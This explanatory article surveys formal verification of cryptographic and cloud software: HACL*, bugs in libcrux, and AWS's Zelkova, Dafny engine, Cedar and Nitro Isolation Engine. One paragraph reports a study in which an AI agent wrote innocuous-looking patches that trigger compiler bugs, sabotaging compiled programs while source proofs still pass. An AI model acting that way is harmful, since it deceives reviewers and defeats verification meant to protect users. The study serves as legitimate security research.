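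The timing proof deals with leaks from code that runs differently for different keys. HACL* stores secrets in a special type of number that a program can't branch on, divide by or use to choose a memory address. To compare two secrets, the program computes a mask, which is all ones if they are equal and all zeros if not, then combines it with other data. The same instructions run in both cases. The team proved on paper that an attacker who sees every branch and every memory address cannot tell apart two runs with different secrets. The proof doesn't cover power consumption or processors whose multiplication time depends on the numbers being multiplied.

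For SHA-256, the HACL* team reduced a 25-page standard to a 70-line specification and wrote 622 lines of code and annotations, which produced 313 lines of C. An earlier proof by Andrew Appel of C code adapted from OpenSSL took about 9,000 lines of Rocq. The comparison favours HACL* partly because its team could write new code to suit the proof, and because an SMT solver automated much of the proving. Ahman and colleagues count 212,000 lines of F* in the whole library now, yielding 101,000 lines of C. That is about two lines of F* per line of C, compared with a ratio of 23 to one for seL4.

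The fastest cryptographic code is often written in assembly language, and the team verified that code with a separate tool, Vale. EverCrypt, another library from the project, puts the C and assembly versions behind a single interface. Some of the assembly code was hard to understand. OpenSSL's routine for AES-GCM, the encryption method behind more than 91% of secure web traffic, encrypts data 12 blocks ahead of the part that authenticates it. One member of the team spent two days convinced that the code was wrong in a corner case, then found an invariant that showed it was right.

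For Curve25519, the proof helped make a faster method usable. Other researchers had published a fast version in 2017, and Mozilla and WireGuard were interested until testers found several bugs in it. The Everest team then verified a design based on that version, which ran faster than the original.

Fiat-Crypto, built in Rocq, generates code together with a proof. Cryspen (2023), the company that develops libcrux, lists it as covering field arithmetic, such as the addition above, in C, Rust and Go. Users need to get the rest of each algorithm elsewhere.

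### The compiler after the proof

The HACL* proofs end at C code, so a compiler can still break the properties they establish. CompCert, a verified C compiler, closes this gap with a refinement proof from the C program to the machine code. Its guarantee doesn't apply to C programs that write outside their memory or do anything else the language leaves undefined, but HACL*'s memory-safety proof rules out such writes. CompCert produces slower code than the common compiler GCC, and the HACL* team expected users who wanted the most speed to choose GCC or its rival Clang.

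*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) studies how much harm an ordinary compiler can do by looking at LLVM, the compiler framework behind Rust. Between July 2024 and September 2026, LLVM's developers fixed at least 124 bugs that produced wrong code and could plausibly affect Rust programs. The study's test programs run on zero-knowledge virtual machines, which issue a cryptographic proof that a compiled program ran correctly. If the compiler translates a program incorrectly, the machine issues a valid proof of the wrong computation.

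In one experiment, the researchers built 13 existing programs with a buggy compiler and with the fixed one. In 447 of 552 comparisons, the results were byte-for-byte identical. The remaining pairs had the same code in a different layout or gave the same output on every input tried. In the other experiment, an AI agent tried to write patches that looked like harmless optimisations, kept the meaning of the source code and triggered a known compiler bug. It succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at a median cost of about $40 per project. In four cases the compiled program then produced a wrong output. For example, a photo editor returned the original picture instead of a darkened one.

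The risk of an accident looks low for existing code. Sabotage is a bigger worry because the patched source is correct, so a proof about it would succeed. A proof about the machine code could expose the change.

Compilers can also undo the timing protection. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, one of HACL*'s creators and now chief research scientist at Cryspen, acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that compilers sometimes turn carefully written code back into code that branches on secrets. Cryspen does not prove that compiled libcrux code is free of such leaks.

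### Thirteen flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs

In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux's code for ML-DSA, a signature algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers, gave different keys and signatures on different machines for the same input. For Arm processors without a special instruction for the hash function SHA-3, libcrux had a substitute routine that nobody had verified, and it passed on the wrong arguments. GitLab's advisory lists wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures as the consequences.

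Nadim Kobeissi of the security firm Symbolic Software then searched Cryspen's libraries for more bugs. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) counts 13 flaws in libcrux and hpke-rs, a library for encrypting messages to a public key. Nine were in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. Symbolic Software isn't a neutral source, because it later published a rival to hpke-rs and its posts attack Cryspen sharply. But it identifies the exact lines of code for its findings, and Cryspen credited Kobeissi with two of the findings in its own advisory (GCVE, *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26*, 2026).

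The table sorts the main flaws by cause, along with some gaps in Cryspen's proof tool that Symbolic Software demonstrated later.

| Flaw | Cause | Effect on running code |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute for the SHA-3 instruction | Unverified code | Wrong keys and signatures |
| Byte-order mistake in one version of libcrux | Unverified code | Failed decryption in Signal |
| Message counter that wraps to zero | Unverified code | Loss of secrecy after 2³² messages |
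| Two faulty checks on ML-DSA signatures | Unverified code | Accepts signatures that the standard forbids |
| Two wrong formulas for ML-KEM | Wrong specification | None |
| Multiplication instruction described as squaring | False assumption about the environment | None |
| Overflow that stops the model but not the program | False assumption about the environment | Constructed example only |
| 12-bit numbers that supposedly fit in one bit | Proof that the build skipped | None |
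| Loops about which F* can prove nothing | Faulty tool | Constructed examples only |

#### Unverified code

The counter in hpke-rs was meant to give each message a different nonce, a number that must never repeat under one key. According to RustSec, the advisory database for Rust, the counter had only 32 bits and went back to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. An attacker could then read messages and forge new ones. OSV's *RUSTSEC-2026-0071* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3, or critical. Few programs would have been at risk, however, since the flaw affects only those that send billions of messages in one session.

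Several others were omissions or slips. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes a decryption routine in which the verified part correctly reported a damaged message, but the unverified wrapper then crashed the whole program. Another wrapper mistakenly threw away five bits of randomness when it made a key, though the remaining 251 bits are still far too many to guess.

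Unverified code can include parts of the algorithms themselves, not just a thin layer around them. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) shows that the build checked 27 modules of the ML-DSA code, mostly low-level arithmetic, but accepted without proof the code that decides whether a signature is valid. That code has to reject signatures containing numbers that are too large. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, their size must be below 130,994, but the code used a limit of 262,066. The signature format cannot hold numbers above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. A dishonest signer could have made signatures that libcrux accepted and other libraries refused. Cryspen fixed this and a related check in March 2026.

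#### Wrong specifications

ML-KEM shortens numbers before sending them and later expands them again. To expand y, a number of d bits, the standard multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computers usually do this by adding half the divisor before they divide and drop the remainder:

expand(y) = ⌊(3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

Cryspen's specification instead added 1664, the right constant for the opposite operation, where the divisor is 3329. With d = 4 and y = 0, the specification gives ⌊1664/16⌋ = 104 (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down), but the right answer is 0. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports this mistake and another, in which the specification of encryption omitted a step. The Rust code was right in both places.

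A completed proof would have exposed both mistakes, because F* cannot prove that correct code matches a wrong formula. But the build accepted the module that connects the code to the specification without checking it. Bhargavan reports that HACL*'s developers found wrong specifications twice in nine years, and both times had to change the code as well as the proofs.

#### False assumptions about the environment

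Proofs about fast code need a description of the processor's special instructions. In Cryspen's description of one kind of multiplication, the definition computed x·x instead of x·y. Symbolic Software's conclusion that every proof built on this definition is unsound seems too strong. A setting hides the definition from the solver, which uses separate statements about how multiplication behaves. According to Symbolic Software, those statements correctly describe the real instruction, which computes x·y. If no proof uses the definition itself, the conclusions should still be true of the hardware. The mistake is still dangerous to leave in place, because the definition contradicts the statements, and a proof that used both could prove anything.

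Cryspen's tool hax, which translates Rust into F*, assumes that a program stops when a sum is too large, which is called overflow. Rust programs do that in test builds, but in the builds that companies normally ship, the number wraps around instead. A proof that overflow never happens avoids this problem, but it has to hold for every caller, including unverified ones.

#### Unchecked proofs and faulty tools

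One lemma in libcrux stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4095, fit into one bit. Somebody had evidently copied it from the one-bit case. No sound checker would accept it, but the build skipped slow proofs by default, and Symbolic Software found no automatic run that turned them on. The project's status file still listed the module as fully verified. This is hard to reconcile with Bhargavan's statement that the company re-verifies all the code before accepting any change.

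Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) also examines hax itself, using five example programs that passed ordinary functional tests. The clearest fault was in how hax handled `while` loops. If the programmer did not name a quantity that shrinks on each pass, hax supplied the constant 0, which can't shrink, so F* could prove nothing about what the loop did. The fix takes one line. In another example, the programmer told F* to assume a false statement, and F* then accepted everything else. This is more a reason to search a project for assumptions before trusting its proofs than a fault in hax.

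Three of the five examples passed F*'s full check. The other two failed it for an unrelated reason, though Symbolic Software points out that projects often skip checking such modules. None of the five was a bug in deployed software.

### How far the findings count against proof

Bhargavan replied for Cryspen in February 2026 that formal verification had never covered the whole library. He described libcrux as young and in pre-release, took the blame for the SHA-3 substitute himself, and wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software answered the same day by pointing to the two wrong formulas and the false lemma. Every listed flaw that affected running code was in code without a proof, so Bhargavan's claim holds for the programs people ran, but it does not hold for the specifications and proofs, which are the reason to choose verified software. The "pre-release"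 label should not reassure users much either, because Signal already depends on the library.

The older HACL* library has a similar history. Besides the two wrong specifications, most of the bugs that users found were in about 1,800 lines of handwritten C that adapt the library to different machines, compared with about 135,000 lines of generated code. Neither record is a controlled comparison, since nobody has searched the verified and unverified parts equally hard. Still, it would be odd for bugs to be concentrated in such a small part of the code if proofs had no effect.

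Failed proofs can also reveal bugs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes an attempt to verify a Rust version of SHA-3. When a program read the output in several pieces, a piece could begin partway through a 64-bit word. When this happened, the code overwrote bytes it had just written for that piece, and a few bytes came out wrong. Programs that read all the output at once never triggered the bug, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA both read it in pieces. The AI agent writing the proof could not complete that case and drafted a bug report with a one-line fix.

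Proofs of this kind are getting much cheaper. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that verified curve25519-dalek, a widely used Rust library, in 11.4 hours for $467. The library's original verification took three people five months. CryptoProver had a head start because it received the contracts for the library's public functions. Its proofs don't cover timing.

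Proofs that take less work to produce won't help users who can't tell what the proofs cover. Libraries like curve25519-dalek contain several versions of the same routine for different processors. On 29 November 2026 RustSec listed an arithmetic bug in the version for processors with AVX-512, a set of instructions for working on many numbers at once. Anyone relying on a proof of the library would need to know whether it covers the version their computer runs. Kobeissi found that Amazon's verified cryptographic library had the same types of failure as libcrux, but that the two projects differed significantly in how clearly they document what their proofs cover and whether they re-run the proofs automatically.

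## Proof tools at Amazon Web Services

Amazon's verified cryptographic library is one of several verified programs at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents out computers and storage over the internet. AWS also uses proof tools on the software that decides who may access a customer's data. Since June 2026 it has rented out virtual machines that a largely verified program isolates from one another. Almost everything known about this work comes from AWS staff, who write mostly about projects that succeeded.

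### Checking access policies with Zelkova

AWS customers control access to their data by writing policies. A policy is a list of statements, each allowing or denying certain people certain actions on certain resources. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it. Long policies with many conditions and wildcards are hard to read, and a mistake can expose a company's files to anyone on the internet.

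AWS built a tool called Zelkova to find such mistakes. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, explain it with a university course that keeps its files in a bucket, AWS's name for a storage container. One policy for the bucket has two statements:

- Allow anyone to read any file in cs240/.
- Deny students permission to read cs240/Answer.pdf.

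Zelkova turns the policy into a formula about an unknown request, in which p is the person asking, a is the action and r is the file. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

(a = read ∧ r begins with "cs240/") ∧ ¬(a = read ∧ p = students ∧ r = "cs240/Answer.pdf")

It is true for exactly the requests that the policy permits. Suppose the university wants to know whether outsiders can read anything. The question adds one more condition:

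p ≠ students ∧ p ≠ teaching assistants

An SMT solver then looks for values of p, a and r that make both lines true. It can choose p = stranger, a = read and r = "cs240/Answer.pdf". The first bracket does not mention p and the second excludes only students, so everyone except the students can read the answers.

If the university changes "anyone" to "students and teaching assistants", the first bracket requires p to be in one of those two groups, while the added condition forbids both. No values satisfy both conditions, so the policy permits no request from an outsider. The result doesn't cover insiders, so students could still read a class roster in the same folder.

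Customers can also ask their own questions by writing a second policy that describes the most access they want to allow. Zelkova then searches for a request that the first policy permits and the second does not. Because the question is written as a policy, customers don't have to learn a separate specification language.

Customers don't have to write anything to answer the most common question, whether a bucket is public. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) describes how AWS extracts the trusted accounts, networks and users from the policy, and treats the policy as public if it grants access to anybody else. The customer sees only the label "Public" or "Not Public" beside each bucket. A later service, IAM Access Analyzer, lists who outside a customer's account can reach each resource, and the customer decides whether that access is intended.

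A tool that only searched for suspicious wildcards would miss some public policies. Backes and colleagues give the example of a message queue that accepts messages from anyone, provided that the source is "mytopic". Adding the prefix `ForAllValues` changes the condition to "if the request names a source, that source is mytopic". A request that names no source then passes, so anyone can send messages to the queue. Zelkova includes this "if" in its formula and reports the queue as public.

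Wildcards make these questions very hard in the worst case. Two standard solvers could not determine whether any text matches the pattern `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. None does, because the second pattern matches everything the first does. AWS wrote an extra solver for such cases. Zelkova runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer, and Backes and colleagues found that it settled 99% of questions within 160 milliseconds. If the solvers run out of time, the service that blocks public access has to treat the bucket as public, which can lock out legitimate users.

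In 2018 Zelkova ran between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. Amazon Science's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers* reports that one solver, cvc5, now performs about a billion checks a day across AWS. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second includes uses of cvc5 outside Zelkova and one policy question can require many solver queries.

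### Replacing the authorization engine

Zelkova's answers are right only if its formulas agree with the authorization engine, the program that grants or denies each request. The engine handles over a billion requests a second for more than 200 AWS services. By 2019 its maintainers found it hard to be sure that a change would not break something for some customer. Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues describe in *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* how AWS spent four years building a verified replacement.

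The old engine was in Java, and the available verifiers struggled with the way it handled errors and changed data in memory. The team therefore wrote a new engine in Dafny and translated it into Java. They first wrote a specification that was easy to read but slow to run. For example, its function for matching text against wildcards fits in about ten lines, but its running time can grow exponentially with the length of the text. The engine's version takes time proportional to at most the square of the length. It has 220 lines, half of which exist only for the proof, and its postcondition requires the same answer as the specification for every pattern and text.

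The engine has 2,751 lines of Dafny code and 11,570 lines of specification and proof, a ratio of about 4 to 1, compared with 23 to 1 for seL4. Another 1,557 lines describe how Java's standard libraries behave, and the proofs assume these descriptions are correct.

The AWS team had to base its specification on what the old engine did, because customers depended on that behaviour, including its quirks. A cryptographic library, by contrast, can take its specification from a published standard. The team proved 52 statements about the specification, such as that a "deny" always overrides an "allow". They also made the specification executable and compared its results with the old engine's. Purely random inputs were of little use because a random request rarely matches a random policy, so the engine denies it at once. The team therefore wrote generators that produced requests and policies likely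 to match.

During 2023 they also shadow-tested the new engine, running it in the background on live requests while the old engine still made the decisions. They started with 0.1% of samples and gradually increased to 100%.

| What the team compared | Inputs | Differences found |
|---|---|---|
| Early specification and old engine | Generated policies and requests | 13, which the team corrected |
| Eight successive versions of the new engine and the old one | Live requests | 7, all due to the specification |
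| New Dafny-to-Java compiler and Dafny's standard compiler | Randomly generated programs | Several bugs in the new compiler |
| New engine and old engine in the month after launch | Live requests | None |

One of the seven differences arose because the team had left milliseconds out of dates to make the proofs easier. They reasoned that a policy change takes seconds to spread through the cloud anyway. But the old engine kept the milliseconds, so some live requests got different answers from the two engines. The proofs were valid but didn't prevent this, because the specification itself was wrong.

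The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests, about 12 days of traffic at a billion requests a second. AWS switched to the new engine in early 2024. The comparison could not reveal mistakes that both engines shared, and the 52 proved statements would rule out only some of those.

The team did not prove its compiler correct. It had written its own because Dafny's standard compiler produced slow Java that was hard to read. The team made the new compiler's output look like handwritten code so that the old engine's operators, who were not Dafny experts, could review the code without reading a proof.

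Across all services, the new engine took 65% less time per request on average. Much of the speedup may come from rewriting a ten-year-old program, since laboratory tests showed an advantage early on. The proofs helped with later optimisations because the team could prove each faster version correct against the same specification. Shadow testing never found a difference caused by an optimisation.

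Chakarov and colleagues do not give the total effort in person-years. Their paper has 38 authors, all then at Amazon, including Rustan Leino, who created Dafny. A third of the effort went into specification, code and proofs, a third into the compiler, and a third into testing. A company that budgeted only for the first part would have underestimated the cost by a factor of three. Maintenance was also a burden, because proofs that broke after unrelated changes sometimes delayed releases by up to 14 days.

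### Testing Cedar against a proved model

The authorization engine controls access to AWS's own services. AWS designed a separate policy language, Cedar, for customers' applications. AWS (2024) illustrates it with TinyTodo, a small application in which people and teams share task lists. The developer writes the access rules as Cedar policies, and the application uses the Cedar engine to check each request. This keeps the rules in one place instead of scattering them through the application's code.

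Nobody has proved that Cedar's production code follows its specification. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a cheaper method, verification-guided development, which works like this:

1. The developers write a short model of the engine that can run, and prove theorems about it in Lean.
2. They write the production engine by hand in Rust.
3. A tool generates policies and requests, runs them through both programs and reports any difference. This is differential testing.

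One theorem concerns the validator, which checks policies before anyone uses them. A developer gives it a schema describing the kinds of users and objects in the application. AWS's *Verification Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023) states that if the policies are valid according to the schema, and the schema fits the actual data and request, then evaluating the request produces no type errors, such as comparing a person's name with a number.

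The theorem is about the model, so it applies to the Rust program only on inputs where the two programs agree. Imperial College London's *Cedar* mentions millions of automated tests of this agreement. The AWS authorization engine has a stronger guarantee because its proof covers the program itself, leaving doubt mainly about the compiler.

The comparisons revealed mistakes in both the model and the Rust production code. HCSS's *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023), a conference abstract, reports dozens of bugs across the two. In some cases the developers checked the model against the production code before trying to prove anything about it, which saved them from attempting proofs about a faulty model. They tested parts that had no model in other ways, such as printing a policy as text, reading it back in and checking that it was still the same policy.

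AWS chose not to compile and ship the Lean model itself because few programmers know Lean, it has few libraries, and it compiles to C, so a compiler bug could create a security hole. An AI agent later found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which lean-zip relies on, and this suggests that AWS's caution was reasonable.

The models were originally in Dafny, and by 2024 the team had moved them to Lean, replacing an automated verifier with a proof assistant. Before the move, the team tried porting part of Cedar to see whether Lean could match the Dafny version's speed and proof size. Speed matters because the model has to run in every test.

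AWS designed the Cedar policy language to be analysed. Any set of Cedar policies translates exactly into logical formulas, so a customer who reorganises the policies can use a tool to check that nobody has gained or lost access. For its older policy language, AWS had to fit the formulas to an existing design.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Virtual machines belonging to different customers often share one computer, and a hypervisor isolates them from each other. AWS's Nitro Hypervisor also creates virtual machines, divides up the computer's resources and runs device drivers. AWS has moved the code that enforces isolation into a much smaller program, the Nitro Isolation Engine. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the old hypervisor wasn't designed for formal proof and was too complex for one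 to be practical.

The isolation engine runs beneath the rest of the hypervisor. According to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), it controls the tables that determine which parts of memory each virtual machine can reach. The rest of the hypervisor, which is larger, still controls when virtual machines start or move, but it must send the isolation engine a request for any step that touches a customer's data. The engine checks each request before carrying it out, so a bug in the rest of the hypervisor should not expose one customer's memory to another. seL4 applies the same idea by moving device drivers out of the kernel.

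#### What the proofs establish

The engine is written in a subset of Rust simple enough to describe in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used for seL4. Each operation has a contract, and the proofs show that the operation always finishes, satisfies its postcondition, and causes no memory or runtime errors. For example, a virtual processor that asks to switch itself on must already be running, so the engine has to return the error "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else unchanged.

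The team proved confidentiality separately. Write s ≈ t if an observer cannot tell the states s and t apart. The engine must then satisfy the following rule:

if s ≈ t, and the same step takes s to s′ and t to t′, then s′ ≈ t′

Amazon Science illustrates this with two machines that each have a public and a private number. Both public numbers are 0, while the private ones are 0 and 1. An observer sees only the public numbers, so the machines look the same. Both machines then run the instruction "if the private number is 1, set the public number to 1". The public numbers become 0 and 1, so the observer can work out the private numbers. An engine that allowed this would break the rule, and the proof would fail. The actual theorem exempts information that a virtual machine is permitted to release. Under a further theorem, for integrity, an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state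 of the others unchanged.

#### Coverage and assumptions

In December 2025 Mulligan announced that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations", but later descriptions are narrower. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* limits the verification to the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, in the summary of a 2026 conference talk, add power management, some utilities and part of the handling of memory faults. They list the management of PCI devices, such as network cards, and of virtual interrupts as future work. Bugs in the unproved parts could be serious, because those parts belong to the same privileged program. AWS calls Nitro the "first formally verified cloud hypervisor", but the proof so far covers only part of one component.

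The proofs also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware work correctly. Saidi's list of proved properties doesn't mention timing leaks, which seL4's proofs also leave out. The engine runs on the Graviton5 processor, which has 192 cores, whereas seL4's proofs are for a single core. Programs on several cores can interfere with one another, so the AWS team used two other tools, Iris and Verus, to prove the engine's locks correct. Amazon Science left its explanation of how the main proof handles such concurrent code to later articles.

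The proof grew from about 260,000 lines in December 2025 to 330,000 by June 2026. According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, an ordinary laptop checked a quarter of a million lines of it in only half an hour.

#### Deployment

AWS released the engine in June 2026 with its first Graviton5 machines. It is always on, so customers who rent these machines don't have to enable it. InfoQ (2026) reported the launch as "mathematically proven isolation between virtual machines" but did not mention the limits on coverage in its passage about the engine.

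Outsiders have had little chance to check the result. AWS published its general tools for proofs about Rust in 2025, but when the isolation engine launched, AWS had only promised to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists a review by the security firm NCC Group under independent validation, but that review was done in 2023, before the Nitro System had the isolation engine.

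### Conditions for routine use

AWS owns the policy languages, authorization engines, hypervisor and processor design, and it suffers directly when one of them fails. It could therefore pay for four years of work on a program of fewer than 3,000 lines and split up its hypervisor to make a proof possible. It could also test the new authorization engine on its own live traffic, which exposed seven mistakes that earlier checks had missed. Volunteer maintainers of open-source libraries seldom have that much money or data.

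The company also employs people who built the tools, including Leino and John Harrison. Harrison developed the proof assistant HOL Light and used it to verify faster code for digital signatures. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, co-wrote the talk on the isolation engine. When a tool fell short, AWS could change it, as it did by writing a solver for Zelkova and a compiler for Dafny. Another company using the same tools would often have to wait for someone else to make such changes.

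The verified programs are small, and AWS chose or created boundaries around them, so their success is limited evidence about larger software. All the projects described here reached customers, so we can't infer from them how many attempts AWS abandoned or how often verification would be worth the effort for a randomly chosen program.

Most people who benefit from the proofs never see them. A Zelkova user reads a label, and a customer with a Graviton5 machine doesn't have to turn the protection on. AWS's own engineers have more contact with formal methods. The company writes on its security blog that engineers on its storage service use automated reasoning every day. But HCSS's *Evolving Verified Cloud Authorization* notes that many developers who work on the code around the authorization engine are not familiar with formal methods. They can review the generated Java, but somebody who knows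 Dafny still has to repair the proofs when the engine changes.

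## What people find hard about proof tools

Few users of proof tools can do as AWS did and change them to suit a project. *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) put 30 questions to 130 experts, including three Turing Award winners. The main obstacles to wider use included a lack of expertise, poor usability and slow tools, according to the summary of the answers in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025). In later studies, researchers watched people at work or asked them about particular projects, so these studies give a better idea of where people get stuck.

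### The people in the studies

Brugger and colleagues interviewed people about verification projects that had gone well or badly. *What's in a Proof?* (Jain, Barke and colleagues, 2025) recorded experts' edits and verifier runs as they solved small problems. *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira, 2025) sorted questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and then ran a survey. *Usability Barriers for Liquid Types* (Gamboa, Reese and colleagues, 2025) studied LiquidHaskell, an automated verifier for Haskell programs. Its users attach conditions to types, such as "a whole number greater than zero", and an SMT solver checks them.

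| Study | Tools | People | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brugger and colleagues | 27 tools, including proof assistants | 30, mostly researchers and doctoral students (29 analysed) | One-hour interviews |
| Jain and colleagues | F*, Verus | 8 experts at Microsoft Research | 17 attempts at four short tasks, with over 18,000 logged events |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Mostly Dafny and Frama-C, a verifier for C | 31, of whom 18 had three years' experience or less | Survey, based partly on 1,420 forum questions |
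| Gamboa and colleagues | LiquidHaskell | 12 newcomers and 7 experienced users | Observed exercises, interviews and walks through past projects |

The samples are small, and many of the participants know the tools unusually well. Seventeen of Brugger and colleagues' 30 interviewees help develop a tool they use, and six of Jain and colleagues' eight experts maintain or design F* or Verus. A problem that stops these people will probably stop an ordinary programmer too, but they may overlook problems that ordinary programmers have, such as gaps in a manual the experts don't need. The numbers also show only how many people mentioned a problem, not how common it is or how much time it takes up.

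The evidence includes almost no one who gave up early. Six of the seven experienced LiquidHaskell users had stopped using it, but all six had built something with it first. Their reasons for stopping mostly had little to do with frustration. Three had projects that didn't need proofs, two no longer used Haskell, and one had moved to a language without refinement types.

Controlled comparisons are rare, and most test a new aid. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students each attempted three Dafny tasks by hand and three with a tool that suggested annotations. They succeeded in 85.7% of the tasks with the tool, clearly more than by hand. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, Carreira et al. (2025) gave 14 students two Dafny problems and let them use ChatGPT on one. Neither experiment measured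 how much a particular obstacle, such as a bad error message, slows people down.

### Installing and learning

Installation seems to have become easier. In Oliveira and colleagues' survey, 67.7% of participants had no trouble with conflicting software versions, and 77.4% had no trouble finding a version that worked with their editor. *Hazel Prover* (2026) says the same of proof assistants used in teaching. Some proof assistants now run in a web browser, including five in *ProofStudio* (2026), whose developers have so far only proposed a user study.

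The survey probably understates the problem, because people who can't install a tool are unlikely to answer questions about using it. One of the LiquidHaskell newcomers, who had a PhD in theorem proving, tried to install the tool before the interview, "failed miserably", and gave this as one reason not to use it in future. Three experienced users had also struggled with installation, and one remembered having to install the solver separately.

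Learning to use the tools takes much longer. Nineteen of Brugger and colleagues' 29 interviewees said verification requires a lot of expertise, and nine of them said it needs a different way of thinking from ordinary programming. An exercise with LiquidHaskell shows one such difference. A function combined two lists, f and b, and when f was empty it used only the first element of b. A developer with more than three years of Haskell experience thought the code failed to handle a case. The code was correct, because the function's type required b to have exactly one more element than f, so when f was empty b had only one element. Haskell programmers usually handle such cases in the code, but LiquidHaskell lets them rule the cases out in the specification, so someone who reads only the code can misunderstand it.

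Most of the beginners in the survey had come across these languages in an optional university course, while 11 of the 13 experienced participants had taught themselves. LiquidHaskell users found few answers online, and two of them ended up asking the researchers who created the tool.

### Writing the specification

Some of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees found it harder to say what a program should do than to prove that the program does it. Eleven considered verification practical only when the requirements are well defined, as they usually are in cryptography.

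A specification can easily be too weak. When LiquidHaskell newcomers had to specify a function that removes the first element of a queue, several wrote conditions that were too loose. One required only that the new queue be shorter than the old one, rather than exactly one element shorter. A function that threw away the whole queue would satisfy that condition. The tool gave no warning, and these participants noticed the problem only when they saw the model answer.

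A specification can also be impossible to satisfy. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025), from Amazon, gives the example of a Dafny function that searches part of a list, from position beg to position end. Its contract says that the position it returns lies between the two, which is impossible if end is beg + 1. Nobody had written the function yet, so Dafny assumed that the contract was true. Anyone who calls the function with such values can then "prove" anything about the code that follows. One experienced LiquidHaskell user made a similar mistake by adding a definition that contradicted another one, and every property in the program then passed.

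People also keep changing the specification while they work on the proof. The Verus experts did most of their specification work in the first quarter of a task but still spent about 10% of their time on it in each later quarter, often because the proof had got stuck. In 2020, Talia Ringer and colleagues used a tool called REPLica to record what users of the proof assistant Rocq did over a month. According to Jain and colleagues, more than three quarters of the proof attempts in that study required changes to the original definitions or specifications.

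Jain and colleagues recommend writing the specification early, because the experts who did so finished faster and succeeded more often. In F*, for example, their median time was 21.9 minutes and they always succeeded. Those who ran the verifier most often took 24.4 minutes and succeeded two thirds of the time. Each group made only two to four attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. The causation could also run the other way, since people run the verifier more often when they are stuck.

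### Finding invariants

The studies seem to conflict on how hard invariants are. Only two of Brugger and colleagues' 29 interviewees mentioned loop invariants as a fundamental challenge, and most people in the survey had no trouble finding or expressing them, while 64.5% struggled to design a proof that the verifier would accept. But Gamboa and colleagues removed an exercise on a complex invariant after it took people in the trial sessions more than 30 minutes. The Verus experts spent about 60% of their time on proof code, which in these tasks was largely loop invariants.

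The survey's wording may explain part of this, since an "inability" to identify invariants doesn't include finding them slowly. The difficulty also depends on the program. A loop over an array often has a familiar invariant, like the one for the copy routine in the first section. An invariant about a whole data structure or operating system can take far longer to find, as the seL4 team learned.

A correct invariant may still be in a form the solver can't use. One Verus expert spent most of a task on a seemingly simple property of parts of a list. The expert then rewrote the invariant as a statement about all positions, and "the 'for all' version worked immediately".

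### Understanding a failed proof

One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees said a common frustration is that when a proof fails, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a bug in the program or only the tool. The following Dafny method shows why. It closes a session by marking it inactive and overwriting its secret key with zeros.

```
method Close()
    modifies this, key
    ensures !active
{
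    active := false;
    var i := 0;
    while i < key.Length
        invariant 0 <= i <= key.Length
    {
        key[i] := 0;
        i := i + 1;
    }
}
```

The session object has a field `active` and a field `key`, which refers to the array that holds the secret. The `modifies` line lets the method change the object's fields (`this`) and the array's contents (`key`). The `ensures` line is the postcondition that the session is inactive when the method returns.

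The code is correct, but Dafny reports two errors. One is that `key[i] := 0` might change an array that the `modifies` line doesn't list. The other is that the postcondition might not hold. Both look absurd, because `key` is on the list and nothing in the loop touches `active`. To make sense of the errors, the user needs to know how Dafny checks loops:

1. Dafny checks one arbitrary pass through the loop. About all earlier passes, it assumes only that they preserved the invariant and changed nothing outside the `modifies` list.
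2. The list includes `this`, so Dafny allows for the possibility that an earlier pass changed the object's fields. It might have set `active` back to true or made `key` refer to another array.
3. The method has permission to change only the array that `key` referred to at the start. If `key` might now refer to another array, Dafny has to reject the assignment. If `active` might now be true, it can't prove the postcondition.

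Adding a second line, `modifies key`, to the loop itself removes both errors, because it tells Dafny that the loop changes only the contents of the array. Neither error message suggests this fix.

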